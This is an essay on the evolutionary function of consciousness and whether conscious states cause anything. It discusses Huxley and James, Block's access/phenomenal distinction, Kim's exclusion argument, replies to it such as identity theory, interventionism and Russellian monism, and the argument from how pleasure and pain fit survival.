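# What consciousness is for: its general and particular evolutionary functions, and whether it causes anything

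## What it means to ask for the function of consciousness

To be conscious is to have experiences, such as tasting salt or feeling a burn. Humans are conscious, and many biologists think other mammals and birds are too. To ask about the function of consciousness is to ask whether having experiences does anything for an animal, and whether consciousness evolved because of what it does.

The dispute goes back to the nineteenth century. The English biologist Thomas Huxley compared the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine produces but which has no influence on the engine. The American psychologist William James disagreed. He thought consciousness looked like an extra organ that presumably helps an animal in the struggle for existence. In *Functions of Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2008) quotes both men and thinks Huxley was probably wrong,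 but concedes that this is hard to prove by argument or experiment.

The dispute has lasted partly because "consciousness" and "function" each have more than one meaning, so people who seem to disagree have sometimes been answering different questions.

### Which consciousness?

Suppose a cook touches a hot pan. Receptors in the skin respond to the heat, and a reflex pulls the hand away. The cook also feels pain, runs cold water over the fingers, warns someone else about the pan and uses a cloth next time.

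The pain hurts, meaning that there is something it is like to have it. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) calls this phenomenal consciousness. He admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only offer near-synonyms, such as "experience", and point to examples. Philosophers call the felt character of a simple experience, such as the hurt of the burn, a quale (plural qualia).

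The content of the cook's pain, roughly that the fingers have touched something very hot, is also available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Block calls this access consciousness. The cook both feels the burn and can talk about it, so it is easy to mistake the function of access for the function of experience. Block's main example is an argument about people with brain damage who do not experience certain things in front of them and cannot reason about those things or act on them deliberately. Several writers had concluded that experience must be what makes information usable. But these patients lack access as well as experience, and the lack of access may be enough to explain what they cannot do. Block thinks the argument has some force, but less than it has been given.

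It is easy to see why access consciousness is useful. A creature would be in danger if information about a burn never reached the systems that control its behaviour. The puzzle is why a creature that already reacts to damage in the right way would also need to feel pain. The Open University course *Introducing consciousness* illustrates this with a robot named Cog. Engineers could program Cog to register a poke in the eye, pull back its head and say "Ouch!", and Cog might still feel nothing. From here on, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness unless the text says otherwise.

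The word "conscious" is also ambiguous because people apply it both to whole creatures and to single mental states. A creature is conscious when it is awake and responsive to its senses, while a state is conscious when it is part of the creature's stream of experience (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2025, *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*). A conscious creature can therefore have states that are not conscious. Subliminal perception is the standard example, and Rosenthal and Weisberg allow that lizards and frogs might be awake all day without a single conscious state.

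Being awake is clearly good for an animal. The cook could not have run the tap under general anaesthetic. But it does not follow that the pain of the burn was useful. David Rosenthal, quoted in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, holds that being a conscious creature greatly helps survival, while the consciousness of particular states has no credible function and probably came along with psychological processes that were already there.

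### Which function?

The heart pumps blood, and that is presumably also why animals have hearts. What a trait does now and why it evolved are separate questions, although for the heart they have the same answer. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, distinguishes a trait's proximate function, the causal role it plays during an organism's life, from its ultimate function, the contribution to survival and reproduction for which it evolved. Seth uses reading as an example of how the two can differ. Human brains read, and reading matters a good deal to modern people, but natural selection presumably did not shape brains for it.

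For the burn, the proximate question is whether the pain helps make the cook run the tap or remember the pan. The ultimate question is whether, in the past, animals that felt pain left more descendants because they felt it. A yes to the proximate question would not settle the ultimate one. Not every effect is a function, either. The heart makes a thudding sound, for example, but the sound doesn't explain how blood circulates or why hearts exist.

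Biologists have several ways to explain how a trait came to exist. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because of something it did. The umbilical cord, for example, nourishes the fetus. A byproduct exists because it comes with another trait that selection favoured. The navel is a byproduct of the cord and has no use of its own. An exaptation is a trait that later took on a new use. Feathers, for example, may have first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. A trait can also spread by chance.

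A byproduct can persist even if it does some harm. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, imagine a species whose useful horns happen to be bright white, which makes the animals easier for predators to see. If the horns could just as well be brown, selection will eventually remove the white. If the only available horn material is white, the colour will stay for as long as the horns do more good than harm. (The "spandrel" of the title is a curved space between the arches under a dome. It exists because arches leave gaps, though it looks as if the architect meant it for paintings.) Pain might be a similar byproduct. If any brain that handles injury well must also produce pain, animals would go on feeling pain whether or not it had any use.

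Whether consciousness is an adaptation also depends on what one counts as part of the trait, which Mikhalevich thinks theorists have mostly neglected. Many accounts of why pain evolved rely on its negative valence, or badness, which steers animals away from harm. On some theories valence is always felt, so selection for valence is also selection for consciousness. On others, a brain can represent a burn as bad without anyone feeling it, so the valence might be the adaptation and the feeling its byproduct.

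Some researchers object to the question itself. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (2016), argue that asking for the function of consciousness is misleading in the same way as asking for the function of life, because the parts of a living cell have functions but life itself does not. Mikhalevich would rather ask how consciousness evolved, since asking for its adaptive function assumes that it has one. This complaint is fair, and it is a reason to distinguish the possible answers from the start.

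### Four claims that people run together

There are at least four things that someone might hold about what consciousness does and why it exists:

1. Consciousness has no physical effects.
2. Consciousness has effects, but natural selection did not favour it for them.
3. Natural selection favoured consciousness for its effects, but something non-conscious could have done the same job.
4. Natural selection favoured consciousness for its effects, and nothing non-conscious could have done the same job.

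Epiphenomenalism, Huxley's position, is the view that brain events cause conscious states but conscious states have no physical effects. On this view, activity in the cook's nervous system causes both the pain and the dash to the tap, but the pain does not help cause the dash, or even the cook's saying "that hurts". The main modern argument for epiphenomenalism starts from the premise that the cook's movements already have sufficient physical causes.

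Epiphenomenalism is primarily a claim about causes, but it has a consequence for evolution. Natural selection cannot act on a trait that has no effects, so, as Robinson and colleagues point out, an epiphenomenalist has to say that consciousness is either a byproduct or an accident.

But someone who thinks that consciousness is a byproduct need not think that it is inert, because byproducts usually have effects. The pinkish-grey colour of the brain's cortex reflects light, although nobody supposes that selection favoured the colour. Similarly, the cook's pain might cause an afternoon of bad temper even if pain never helped an ancestor to survive. Confusingly, Seth uses the name "biological epiphenomenalism" for the view that consciousness has effects that never mattered to reproduction, and other authors use similar labels. Here "epiphenomenalism" means only the denial of physical effects.

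The answer may also differ between kinds of experience. Flanagan and Polger, in *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism* (2002), consider the possibility that conscious seeing is an adaptation while dreams are not. They argue that this would cast less doubt than people have feared on whether consciousness causes anything.

Robinson and colleagues call claims 3 and 4 the weak and strong readings of adaptationism about consciousness. They explain the weak reading by comparing consciousness to DNA. Organisms on Earth cannot replicate without DNA. A different molecule might have served elsewhere, but nobody infers from this that DNA does nothing. Likewise, the weak adaptationist thinks consciousness performs a necessary function in animals built like us, though a differently built creature might manage without it.

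Strong adaptationism is much harder to defend. Its supporters have to show that no possible creature or machine could do the same job without feeling anything. Robinson and colleagues doubt that anyone can show this, given how many mental tasks computers already perform, apparently without needing experience. But a trait only has to have done better than the variants that actually arose to be an adaptation, even if something else could have done the same job.

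### Why "replaceable" does not mean "idle"

Conscious inessentialism is the view that any intelligent activity we carry out consciously could in principle go on without consciousness. The definition is the philosopher Owen Flanagan's, and Flanagan and Polger (1995) defend the view in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*. Introspection requires consciousness if it just means reporting one's conscious experiences, but Seth sets such exceptions aside because they depend on how one defines a word.

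Inessentialism is easiest to understand through zombies. Here, a zombie counterpart is a non-conscious mechanism that would produce the same behaviour as a conscious one. The cook's zombie counterpart would have heat sensors connected to the right actions. It would snatch back its hand, run the tap and warn the others in the kitchen, all without feeling pain. Flanagan and Polger describe such a mechanism in reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had wondered why pain has to hurt so much when a loud bell in the mind's ear might have served as the alarm. They think nobody, including Dennett, has a good answer.

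Philosophers also use "zombie" for an exact physical copy of a person that lacks consciousness. Inessentialism does not require such copies to be possible. Seth can accept that a different, unconscious mechanism might produce the same behaviour while denying that two brains in exactly the same physical state could differ in whether they are conscious.

Of the four claims, inessentialism rules out only strong adaptationism. It is compatible with epiphenomenalism but does not entail it. Much confusion has come from inferring that, because a zombie could do everything the cook does, the cook's pain contributes nothing. Block compares this to inferring that the water in a hydraulic computer does nothing because an electrical computer could perform the same calculations without it. The hydraulic computer calculates by moving water and would stop if drained. The zombie cook likewise has some other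 mechanism in place of the real cook's pain. Its success shows that the job can be done in more than one way, but leaves open whether pain does that job in us.

Flanagan and Polger themselves say that consciousness may be inessential to intelligent life in general and still essential to our kind. Polger made the point again in *Zombies explained* (2000), against Dennett's argument that anyone who accepts that zombies are possible must also accept epiphenomenalism.

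The inference fails in the other direction too. Seth describes a case in which some behaviour requires a kind of brain activity that inevitably gives rise to consciousness. A zombie counterpart would then be impossible, so inessentialism would be false, but consciousness might still contribute nothing to the behaviour. An experiment in which people manage a task without awareness is therefore evidence that consciousness is not necessary for that task, but it does not settle whether consciousness contributes when it is present.

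### Velmans' question

Why did brains become conscious at all, if they could do their work without experience? The biologist Thurston Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, calls this Velmans' question, after the psychologist Max Velmans. Others had asked why the brain does not operate "in the dark", but Velmans (2012), in *The evolution of consciousness*, put the problem in evolutionary terms. Velmans argues that experiences do not themselves carry out the information processing that theorists attribute to them. This makes it harder to explain, in Darwinian terms, that experiences persisted because they helped their owners reproduce.

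Lacalli rejects epiphenomenalism and thinks the question has an answer. Finding it would require naming a task that consciousness did better than the non-conscious alternatives. Lacalli's standard shifts a little. In one place consciousness has to outperform "all possible" alternatives, which Lacalli admits may be impossible to show in the present state of neuroscience, and in another it has to outperform all the available ones. The second test seems right, since natural selection can favor a trait only over alternatives that arose. It is still hard to meet, because nobody knows what those alternatives were.

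Lacalli divides the functions of consciousness into general and particular ones. A general function is an effect that consciousness has regardless of what it was first used for or how it influences behaviour, and Lacalli proposes two, a wider range of behaviour and faster changes in behaviour. A particular function is a specific task, in a specific brain system, for which selection favoured consciousness. For example, selection might first have favoured conscious pain because it held an animal back from something that had hurt it before. In Lacalli's view, only a particular function can answer Velmans' question, because a non-conscious mechanism might in principle have provided the general benefits just as well.

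## Can a conscious state cause a physical event?

Lacalli's general and particular functions are all effects of consciousness, so none of them exists if conscious states never cause physical events. Some philosophers and scientists think conscious states never do. Their case rests more on what physiologists know about behaviour than on anything about consciousness. The senses and other nerves drive the nerves that move muscles, and there seems to be no point in this sequence at which a feeling could act.

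### Huxley's automata

*On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874) begins with Descartes, who noticed that people make coordinated, useful movements by reflex and wondered whether animals do everything that way. Huxley thought physiology had since made the idea far more plausible.

Huxley took all of the following movements to be unconscious. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing in his feet and cannot move them, yet if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up as vigorously as ever. A frog with a severed spinal cord rubs acetic acid off its side with the nearest foot, and if an experimenter holds that leg, it eventually reaches across with the other. A frog without the front part of its brain sits still and seems blind. But it swims if someone throws it into water, and it climbs carefully over a slowly turning hand to keep its balance. When prodded,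 it jumps around a book in its way.

Huxley's human example was Sergeant F., a French soldier with a bullet wound to the head. Every few weeks F. passed into a peculiar state for fifteen to thirty hours. He walked, dressed, ate and smoked as usual, but he showed no sign of pain from pins or electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once, while he was writing to his general to recommend himself for a medal, his doctor kept pulling away the top sheet of paper. F. finished on a page that held only his signature. He then read over the blank part, moving his lips, and wrote in corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley conceded that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious in this state.

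Descartes's followers had concluded that animals feel nothing. Huxley disagreed, partly because other vertebrates have a less developed version of the brain region on which human consciousness seems to depend. He proposed that animals are conscious machines whose sensations are caused by changes in the nervous system, much as hammering heats an iron rod. He saw no evidence that the sensations ever change the nervous system in return, so he compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no effect on the engine. He thought people were conscious machines too, and that the feeling of deciding to act is only a sign of the brain state that causes the action. The word "epiphenomenalism" came later, apparently from Huxley's opponent William James, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

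The frogs are weaker evidence than Huxley wanted. He wrote that a frog gets around just as well without consciousness as with it, but the frog he described would starve rather than feed itself. The operation removed both consciousness and brain tissue, so nobody could tell which loss was responsible. Even a frog that managed perfectly would only have had a good substitute for consciousness. Huxley's other point has lasted better. If nervous events account for every movement of an intact animal, it is hard to see what a feeling could add.

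### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned that thought into the argument around which most of the modern debate revolves. Suppose a jug of hot water tips over someone's foot. The foot jerks back, the person feels a burning pain and then hobbles to the bathroom to run cold water over the burn. Common sense counts the pain among the causes of the hobbling. Slightly simplified, the case against this in Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, has three premises:

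1. *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
2. *Distinctness.* The pain is not itself a physical event.
3. *No double causation.* An event with one sufficient cause has no separate cause at the same time, except in unusual cases such as a murder in which each of two stab wounds would have killed. Human actions are not routinely like that.

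The hobbling is a physical event, so by closure something physical was enough to cause it, presumably brain activity at the time of the pain. By distinctness, the pain was not that activity. If there is no double causation, nothing else happening at that time caused the hobbling, so the pain did not cause it.

The usual support for closure is the record of the sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) points out that physicists have never had to explain a physical event by a mental cause, although many physical events are still unexplained. Closure is weaker than it may sound. Kim notes that it is compatible with the existence of souls and, by itself, even allows physical events to have non-physical causes as well as physical ones.

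This is why the argument also needs the premise about double causation. It would be a strange coincidence if two independent processes produced the same movement every time anyone acted. The philosopher William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, raises two more difficulties in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999). First, if the brain activity would have been enough anyway, the pain made no difference, and people want pain to make a difference. Second, no one would ever have grounds for supposing that the extra cause was there.

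Robinson (2019), in *Notes to Epiphenomenalism*, separates the view that mental events have no effects from the milder view that they can affect other mental events but nothing physical. Kim's fuller version of the argument challenges the milder view too, at least for physicalists. Suppose the pain makes the person dread the blisters. Most physicalists accept that the mental *supervenes* on the physical, meaning that what happens in the body completely determines what happens in the mind. So the dread has a base in the brain, and whenever that base is present the dread must be present, whatever came before. The pain could then produce the dread only by producing its base, just as the only way to relieve a headache is to do something to the brain. But the pain also has a base, which is already sufficient to cause the base of the dread. The pain would then come before the dread without causing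 it, as one shadow of a moving car comes before the next.

Kim concluded that anyone who wants mental causation should, where possible, give up the claim that mental states are distinct from physical ones, and he thought this was possible for beliefs and desires. His method is to define a mental state by its causes and effects, then look for the brain state that has them. If "pain" meant the state that tissue damage causes and that causes wincing, pain would be a brain state and would have all of that brain state's effects. But Kim thought the feel of pain can't be defined this way, because two people could in principle have states with the same causes and effects that felt different. He called the intrinsic qualities of experience "causally impotent", as quoted in Andrew Melnyk's review of the book, *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*.

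Kim still left experience some causal role. He argued that the similarities and differences between experiences show up in behaviour, according to the bookseller Akademika's description of the book (2013). A person could then tell a burn from an itch because the two feel different, although how each one feels in itself would have no effect.

### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest solution to the exclusion problem is to hold that the pain is the brain activity. *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem* (Robb, 2013) takes this position. A physical property cannot exclude a mental property as a cause if the two are the same property.

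It matters that Robb identifies properties and not just events. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing plays no part in breaking it. Similarly, if the pain were a brain event that had a painful quality in addition to its electrical and chemical ones, the painful quality might play no part in causing the hobbling.

Many people find it hard to believe that pain just is a pattern of neural activity, as the identity theory claims, and nothing known about neurons explains why that activity should hurt. Octopus brains are also so unlike ours that, if octopuses feel pain, pain in general can hardly be one kind of human brain state. An identity theorist must either say that human pain and octopus pain are different properties or find something that the two brains share. Kim also doubted that evidence could ever support the identity. He argued that once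 scientists have explained the brain activity, adding that it is the pain merely redescribes what they have explained. Melnyk answers that simplicity can support an identity, since it is simpler to suppose one kind of state than two that always occur together. That seems a fair answer, and simplicity is also one reason to believe that water is H2O rather than something that always accompanies it.

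Non-reductive physicalists agree that the pain is distinct from the brain activity, but think that the brain activity constitutes or "realises" it. They deny that two causes so closely related have to compete. In Melnyk's example, five whiskies are enough to make him tipsy, and so is the alcohol in them. Drinking the whisky is not the same as drinking the alcohol, because whisky is not pure alcohol, but nobody would count them as independent causes, as they would two stabbings. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker suggested that the causal powers of a mental state are some of the powers of the brain state that realises it. Kim replied that this assumes the point in question, that the mental state has any causal powers.

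The whisky example is convincing because anyone can see why five whiskies contain a certain amount of alcohol. Pain raises a further problem, because nobody understands why the firing of certain neurons should amount to a burning feeling. Robinson argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even if the two are necessarily connected, a connection nobody understands doesn't explain how the feeling affects behaviour. Non-reductive physicalism therefore works better for beliefs, which can plausibly be defined by what they do, than for pain.

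Interactionist dualists deny closure. They think that the pain is non-physical but still moves the body. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial mind could push anything without being able to touch it. Her question is now a somewhat weaker objection, because physicists no longer think that all causes work by contact. The conservation of energy is not a decisive objection either. The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without adding to it.

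The more serious problem is empirical. If interactionists are right, then when pain from a scalded foot makes someone go to the bathroom, some neurons behave in a way that their physical inputs do not account for. Some writers think that chemistry or quantum physics leaves room for this, but nobody has found where pain affects neurons in this way.

A dualist could instead keep closure and accept double causation, where the pain and the brain activity would each have been enough to make the person hobble. But if the pain vanished, the brain activity would continue and the person would still hobble, so natural selection would have had nothing to favour the pain for.

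Russellian monism is named after Bertrand Russell, who held that physics describes how particles affect one another but not what they are like in themselves. Russellian monists propose that consciousness, or something from which it is built, is the inner nature of physical things. The pain would then be part of what the brain activity is in itself, not a competing cause. Monists can therefore accept closure and deny only that the pain is separate from the physical cause.

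The philosopher Denis Robinson raised a puzzle for this view. If quarks had a different inner nature but obeyed exactly the same laws, every measurement would come out as it does now, and the person would presumably still hobble. So the inner nature of quarks can seem to make no difference to anything. A monist can reply that this only shows that one inner nature could replace another, and that the actual one could still have effects. Scale poses a harder problem. William Robinson observes that people's particles are always present but none of their sensations are. So the inner nature of a single particle cannot by itself be a burning pain, and Russellian monists still have to explain how the inner natures of many particles add up to such a pain.

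### Changing the pain and nothing else

Some of Kim's critics think the problem comes from his idea of causation. For Kim, a cause produces its effect. On an interventionist account, X causes Y if changing X would change Y. Pain seems to pass this test easily. If the person with the scalded foot had taken a strong enough painkiller, they might not have run to the bathroom.

But a painkiller also acts on the brain. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, and if the barometer had not fallen there would probably have been no storm, but low pressure causes both. Epiphenomenalists think that pain is like the barometer reading and brain activity is like the pressure.

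Anyone can settle the barometer case by moving the needle without changing the air pressure. The philosophers Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober give a biological example. Mice with long tails tend to have offspring with long tails. If an experimenter cuts the parents' tails short, their genes stay the same and the offspring's tails are no shorter, so the parents' long tails did not cause the offspring's.

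The equivalent test for pain would remove the hurt and leave its neural basis unchanged. If the neural activity is the pain, or realises it, this is impossible even in principle. Shapiro and Sober infer that it makes no sense to demand that pain contribute something beyond its neural basis, so its failure to do so is no reason to deny that it is a cause. Michael Baumgartner objects that interventionists explain causal claims through this sort of controlled change. If the change is impossible, they may not be entitled to say that the pain causes the hobbling either. James Woodward has defended interventionism against this criticism. But Robinson observes that removing a reason to doubt that feelings are causes does not give us a reason to believe that they are.

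The test makes better sense for dualists, who usually think that the link between brain activity and pain is a law of nature that could have been different. They can at least conceive of removing the pain and leaving the brain as it is. But if closure is true, the person would still hobble, so by this test the pain does not cause the hobbling. Interventionism therefore helps only people who already think that pain cannot be separated from its neural basis.

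Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues more broadly that the exclusion argument does not fit any systematic theory of causation. Epiphenomenalists could grant that pain causes hobbling in some sense of "cause" and still think they were right about the important point if the brain alone produces the hobbling.

Researchers also have difficulty changing a feeling by itself in the laboratory. They often compare people who are aware of something with people who are not, but the two groups differ in their brains as well as their experiences. A difference in behavior is therefore not enough to show that the experience caused it.

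### Could an epiphenomenalist know that anything hurts?

Suppose the person with the scalded foot says "This is agony". If epiphenomenalism is true, the agony had no part in producing the words. It seems that the person would have said them even without the agony, in which case it is unclear why anyone, including the speaker, should trust them. The same problem applies to everything epiphenomenalists have written in defence of their view. Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection, and Robinson himself considers it the most powerful reason to reject epiphenomenalism.

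The objection assumes that people can know about a pain only if the pain causes their knowledge. Robinson denies this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If interactionists are right, the pain causes one brain event, which causes another, and so on until the person speaks. Nothing in the last of these events shows whether the pain helped cause it or only the pain's own cause did. Robinson suggests that this event is a source of knowledge because it would not have happened without the pain. But this is equally true if a single brain event causes both the pain and, separately, the words.

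The objector imagines that the pain is missing while the brain stays exactly the same, in which case the person still says the words, whereas Robinson imagines the ordinary way of being without pain, in which the jug never tipped over, the brain is in a different state, and the person doesn't say them.

Robinson's reply therefore depends on a reliable law connecting brain events with pains. Michael Pauen asked how an epiphenomenalist could know that such a law exists. The evidence would have to include memories of past pains, which on this view those pains did nothing to produce. Alexander Staudacher thinks that this asks too much, since physicists do not have to prove that they are not brains in vats before doing physics. *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014) tried to shift the burden of proof back to Robinson, and Strøm-Hansen's *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge* (2021) defended him.

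The philosopher David Chalmers answers instead that people's knowledge of their own experiences does not depend on causes. He thinks that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that an experience is part of the belief about it, so a physical duplicate who felt nothing would not have the same belief or the same justification.

This may explain how the person knows about the agony, but not why the person reports it truly, since the duplicate would say the same words. So epiphenomenalists can consistently claim to know that they are in pain, but they cannot use the pain itself to explain what they say about it. If unfeeling physical duplicates of us are possible, they would have written the same books about consciousness. This is hard to accept, but it does not refute epiphenomenalism.

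### Before and after the burn

A more recent attempt to show that pain has effects starts from neurology. In *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, Ukachoke (2026) goes through the events around a scalded foot and asks which of them the pain could have influenced. The analysis is theoretical and includes no new experiments.

Many bodily responses happen before the pain arises or while it is arising. Receptors in the skin send signals towards the spinal cord, and some of these travel back down side branches and make the foot red and swollen. A spinal reflex jerks the foot away. Other signals make the person blink, grimace and cry out, stop what they are doing and turn towards the injury. Heart rate and blood pressure rise. A cause has to come before its effect, so the pain cannot have caused any of these responses, although Ukachoke allows that it might influence the later stages of longer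 ones.

Ukachoke divides what a person does afterwards into two groups. Some activities concern how the pain feels, such as remembering it, comparing it with other pains or describing it as burning. Inspecting the foot, working out what happened and planning how to prevent it from happening again do not. Ukachoke thinks the pain may not be needed for this second group, because robots can do similar things. Whether pain influences these activities in people is an empirical question.

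For the first kind, Ukachoke thinks the pain is indispensable. The circuits that remember and describe a pain need information about what it is like, and normally that information doesn't exist unless the pain has occurred. The memory and the report are of burning if the pain burns, and of throbbing if it throbs. The pain supplies this information but exerts no force, and the neurons do all the mechanical work. Ukachoke calls this causal efficacy in a "restricted, information-based sense".

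This probably does not escape the exclusion argument. Signals in the brain carry the information to the circuits for memory and speech, and if closure is true, those signals are a sufficient cause of what the circuits do. If the pain is identical with the information the signals carry, it has effects, but only because of that identity. If the pain is something else, it is either redundant or an exception to closure. Ukachoke raises the possibility of identity and says that the conclusions do not depend on it, but they seem to depend on it or on some equally close relation. An epiphenomenalist can accept that reports of pain never occur without pain and that they vary with it, because a common cause of both would produce that pattern.

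Ukachoke also argues that a pain that causes nothing could not be the pain people experience, because it would play no part in producing their awareness of it. But this assumes that people can be aware of a pain only if it causes their awareness, which Robinson and Chalmers deny.

Sorting the events is still useful. Ukachoke is most confident that pain causes people to remember and describe how it felt. The responses that do most to protect a foot either come too early for the pain to have caused them or might happen without it. Anyone who thinks pain evolved because it protects animals has to show that it also affects what they do about an injury, perhaps through their memory of how much it hurt.

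### Who defends inert consciousness now?

The philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell defends epiphenomenalism in a 2024 essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas. She argues that physical causes completely explain physical events and that consciousness is not physical, so consciousness does not explain what bodies do. Most people think it obvious that pain makes them pull their hands away from hot pans, but Yetter-Chappell replies that people are poor judges of causation because they infer it from seeing one event follow another. Her example is someone watching tennis on a screen, who seems to see the racket drive the ball over the net when only pixels are changing colour.

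The example shows that the impression of causing something could be mistaken, but it gives no reason to think that it is, and Yetter-Chappell doesn't claim that it does. The positive case rests on dualism, as does the reply to the objection about self-knowledge. According to that reply, a person is a conscious subject rather than a body with consciousness added, so an unfeeling physical duplicate would not share the person's beliefs. Yetter-Chappell also argues that experiences would still matter if they had no physical effects, because they would still be what gives a life its value.

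The psychologists Peter Halligan and David Oakley also think that consciousness controls nothing, but they do not argue from dualism. They compare it to a rainbow, which accompanies events in the atmosphere without influencing them. In their view, non-conscious brain systems produce our thoughts and decisions, and we become aware only of the results. But awareness that came too late to make a decision could still affect what a person remembered or said about it, so its lateness would not establish strict epiphenomenalism.

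The psychologist Susan Blackmore calls consciousness an illusion, meaning that it is not what it seems to be rather than that it does not exist. Illusionists think that the brain misleads people into believing that their experiences have special inner qualities. Their view is easily confused with epiphenomenalism, because illusionists and epiphenomenalists both deny that such qualities cause physical events. But Yetter-Chappell thinks that the qualities are real and do nothing, whereas illusionists think that they do not exist. Illusionists also think that the brain process behind the belief in these qualities has many effects, including the many books and papers people have written about consciousness.

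### What identity leaves unanswered

The identity theory gives conscious states physical effects more straightforwardly than the other replies to Kim do. If the pain is a certain pattern of brain activity, then the pain does whatever that activity does. It may send the person to the bathroom, and similar pains may have helped the person's ancestors survive.

This may still leave Velmans' question unanswered. If natural selection favoured a brain mechanism because it made animals look after their injuries, and the mechanism's activity is pain, that identity does not explain why animals ended up with this mechanism rather than an unfelt one that did the same job. Theorists who identify experiences with patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field also have to explain why an unfelt pattern would not have been enough.

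If pain is a kind of brain activity, as identity theorists hold, asking why that activity comes with pain makes no more sense than asking why H2O comes with water. We can still ask why evolution produced that kind of activity and not another.

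## Does natural selection show that consciousness has effects?

Burns hurt, and food is pleasant to a hungry animal. Natural selection can explain this if feelings affect behaviour, but if they do nothing, it is hard to see why burns should not be pleasant and food painful. William James thought that this counted strongly against Huxley's view that people are conscious automata, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right. A more recent argument is that consciousness is complex and so is probably an adaptation, as complex organs nearly always are. If either argument works, we have an evolutionary reason to reject epiphenomenalism that does not depend on a theory of causation.

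### Why harmful things hurt

The argument dates from 1879, when James, in *Are We Automata?*, pointed out that pains generally go with harmful experiences and pleasures with beneficial ones. Starvation, suffocation, wounds and working when exhausted are all unpleasant, while filling an empty stomach and resting after effort are pleasant. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had already explained this by natural selection. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within a few minutes.

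James noticed that Spencer's explanation works only if the enjoyment affects what the animal does. If feelings had no such effect, an animal could feel a thrill whenever fire touched it and agony with every breath, and still run from fires and breathe normally. It would survive as well as any other animal, so selection could not eliminate it.

The pattern has exceptions. Many people enjoy being drunk, for example, even though it is harmful. James replied that the exceptions involve experiences that are either not vital or not universal. Borrowing a remark from the physiologist Fick, he said that if every river ran with alcohol, either everyone would hate it or people would have evolved to drink it safely. Chronic pain is a more serious exception because it can be severe without protecting anyone. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* cites Kenneth Sufka, who argues that chronic pain is a harmful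 by-product of ordinary pain and the nervous system's ability to change, both of which are useful. James needed only a general tendency, however, and there clearly is one.

James also argued more broadly that consciousness is useful. A frog's spinal cord does a few things very reliably. A human brain can respond to tiny differences in a situation, but James thought this sensitivity made it erratic, and he compared its behavior to throws of dice. He suggested that consciousness loads the dice by strengthening the nerve processes that serve the animal's interests and damping the others. He later supported this with two observations in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Consciousness is intense when people hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades as an action becomes habitual. An animal that has lost part of its brain behaves abnormally at first but improves from day to day, as if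 something were correcting its mistakes.

Neither observation is strong evidence. A hesitating brain is presumably doing more than a brain carrying out a habit, so an epiphenomenalist would also expect more experience during hesitation. The recovery might have happened because the remaining brain tissue reorganised itself. James had conceded in 1879 that an unstable brain might turn out to act appropriately on average without help from consciousness. The argument from pleasure and pain is the part of his case that has lasted.

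### The polar bear's coat

The philosopher Karl Popper later gave a simpler evolutionary argument. As Mørch reconstructs it in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017), the argument is that consciousness evolved and useless things do not evolve, so Huxley was wrong, because his view implies that consciousness is useless. The obvious problem with this argument is that useless things do evolve.

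Frank Jackson made this point in 1982 with the example of a polar bear's coat. The coat's thickness keeps the bear warm but also makes the coat heavy, which slows the bear down. Selection favoured the coat for its warmth, and the weight came with it, which is consistent with Darwin's theory. Jackson thought that selection could similarly have favoured certain brain processes for what they do, and that experiences could have come with those processes without having any effects themselves.

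The coat is a good answer to Popper because it shows that selection can preserve a trait without favouring it, although the coat's weight is not inert, since it does affect the bear. It answers James less well, because he wanted to know why animals have particular feelings in particular circumstances. We can work out that a thick coat will be heavy, because more fur weighs more, but we can't work out from the brain process that drives an animal away from a fire that this process must hurt. Suggesting that feelings in general might be by-products does little to answer his question.

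### How strong is the evidence?

Mørch reads James as arguing to the best explanation. On this reading, the argument compares how likely the fit between feelings and survival would be if feelings affect behaviour with how likely it would be if they do not. If feelings do nothing, the reverse arrangement, in which harmful things feel good and beneficial things feel bad, seems just as likely as the actual one. Pain might also have accompanied something harmless and constant, such as seeing colours or hearing background noise. So the probability of the actual fit arising by chance is below one half, and perhaps far below it.

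The general rule for updating on evidence of this kind is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the fit if feelings affect behaviour ÷ probability of the fit if they do not)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of the fit is 0.9 if feelings have effects and 0.1 if they do not. The fit then multiplies the odds that feelings have effects by nine, so someone who began undecided should end up 90 per cent confident that they do. Someone who began at only 10 per cent, because they found Kim's exclusion argument persuasive, should end up at 50 per cent. With numbers like these, James's argument would be a serious problem for epiphenomenalism, though it would not prove that feelings have effects.

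The fit might just be luck. It is certainly fortunate, since life would be terrible if breathing were agony and people found themselves doing it anyway. Mørch points out that good luck does not always need an explanation. If someone wins a lottery ten times in a row, we suspect cheating because we know that people cheat. If we could rule that out, we might have to accept that the person was lucky. The fit is worth explaining because it is fairly improbable by chance and seems much less improbable on another hypothesis.

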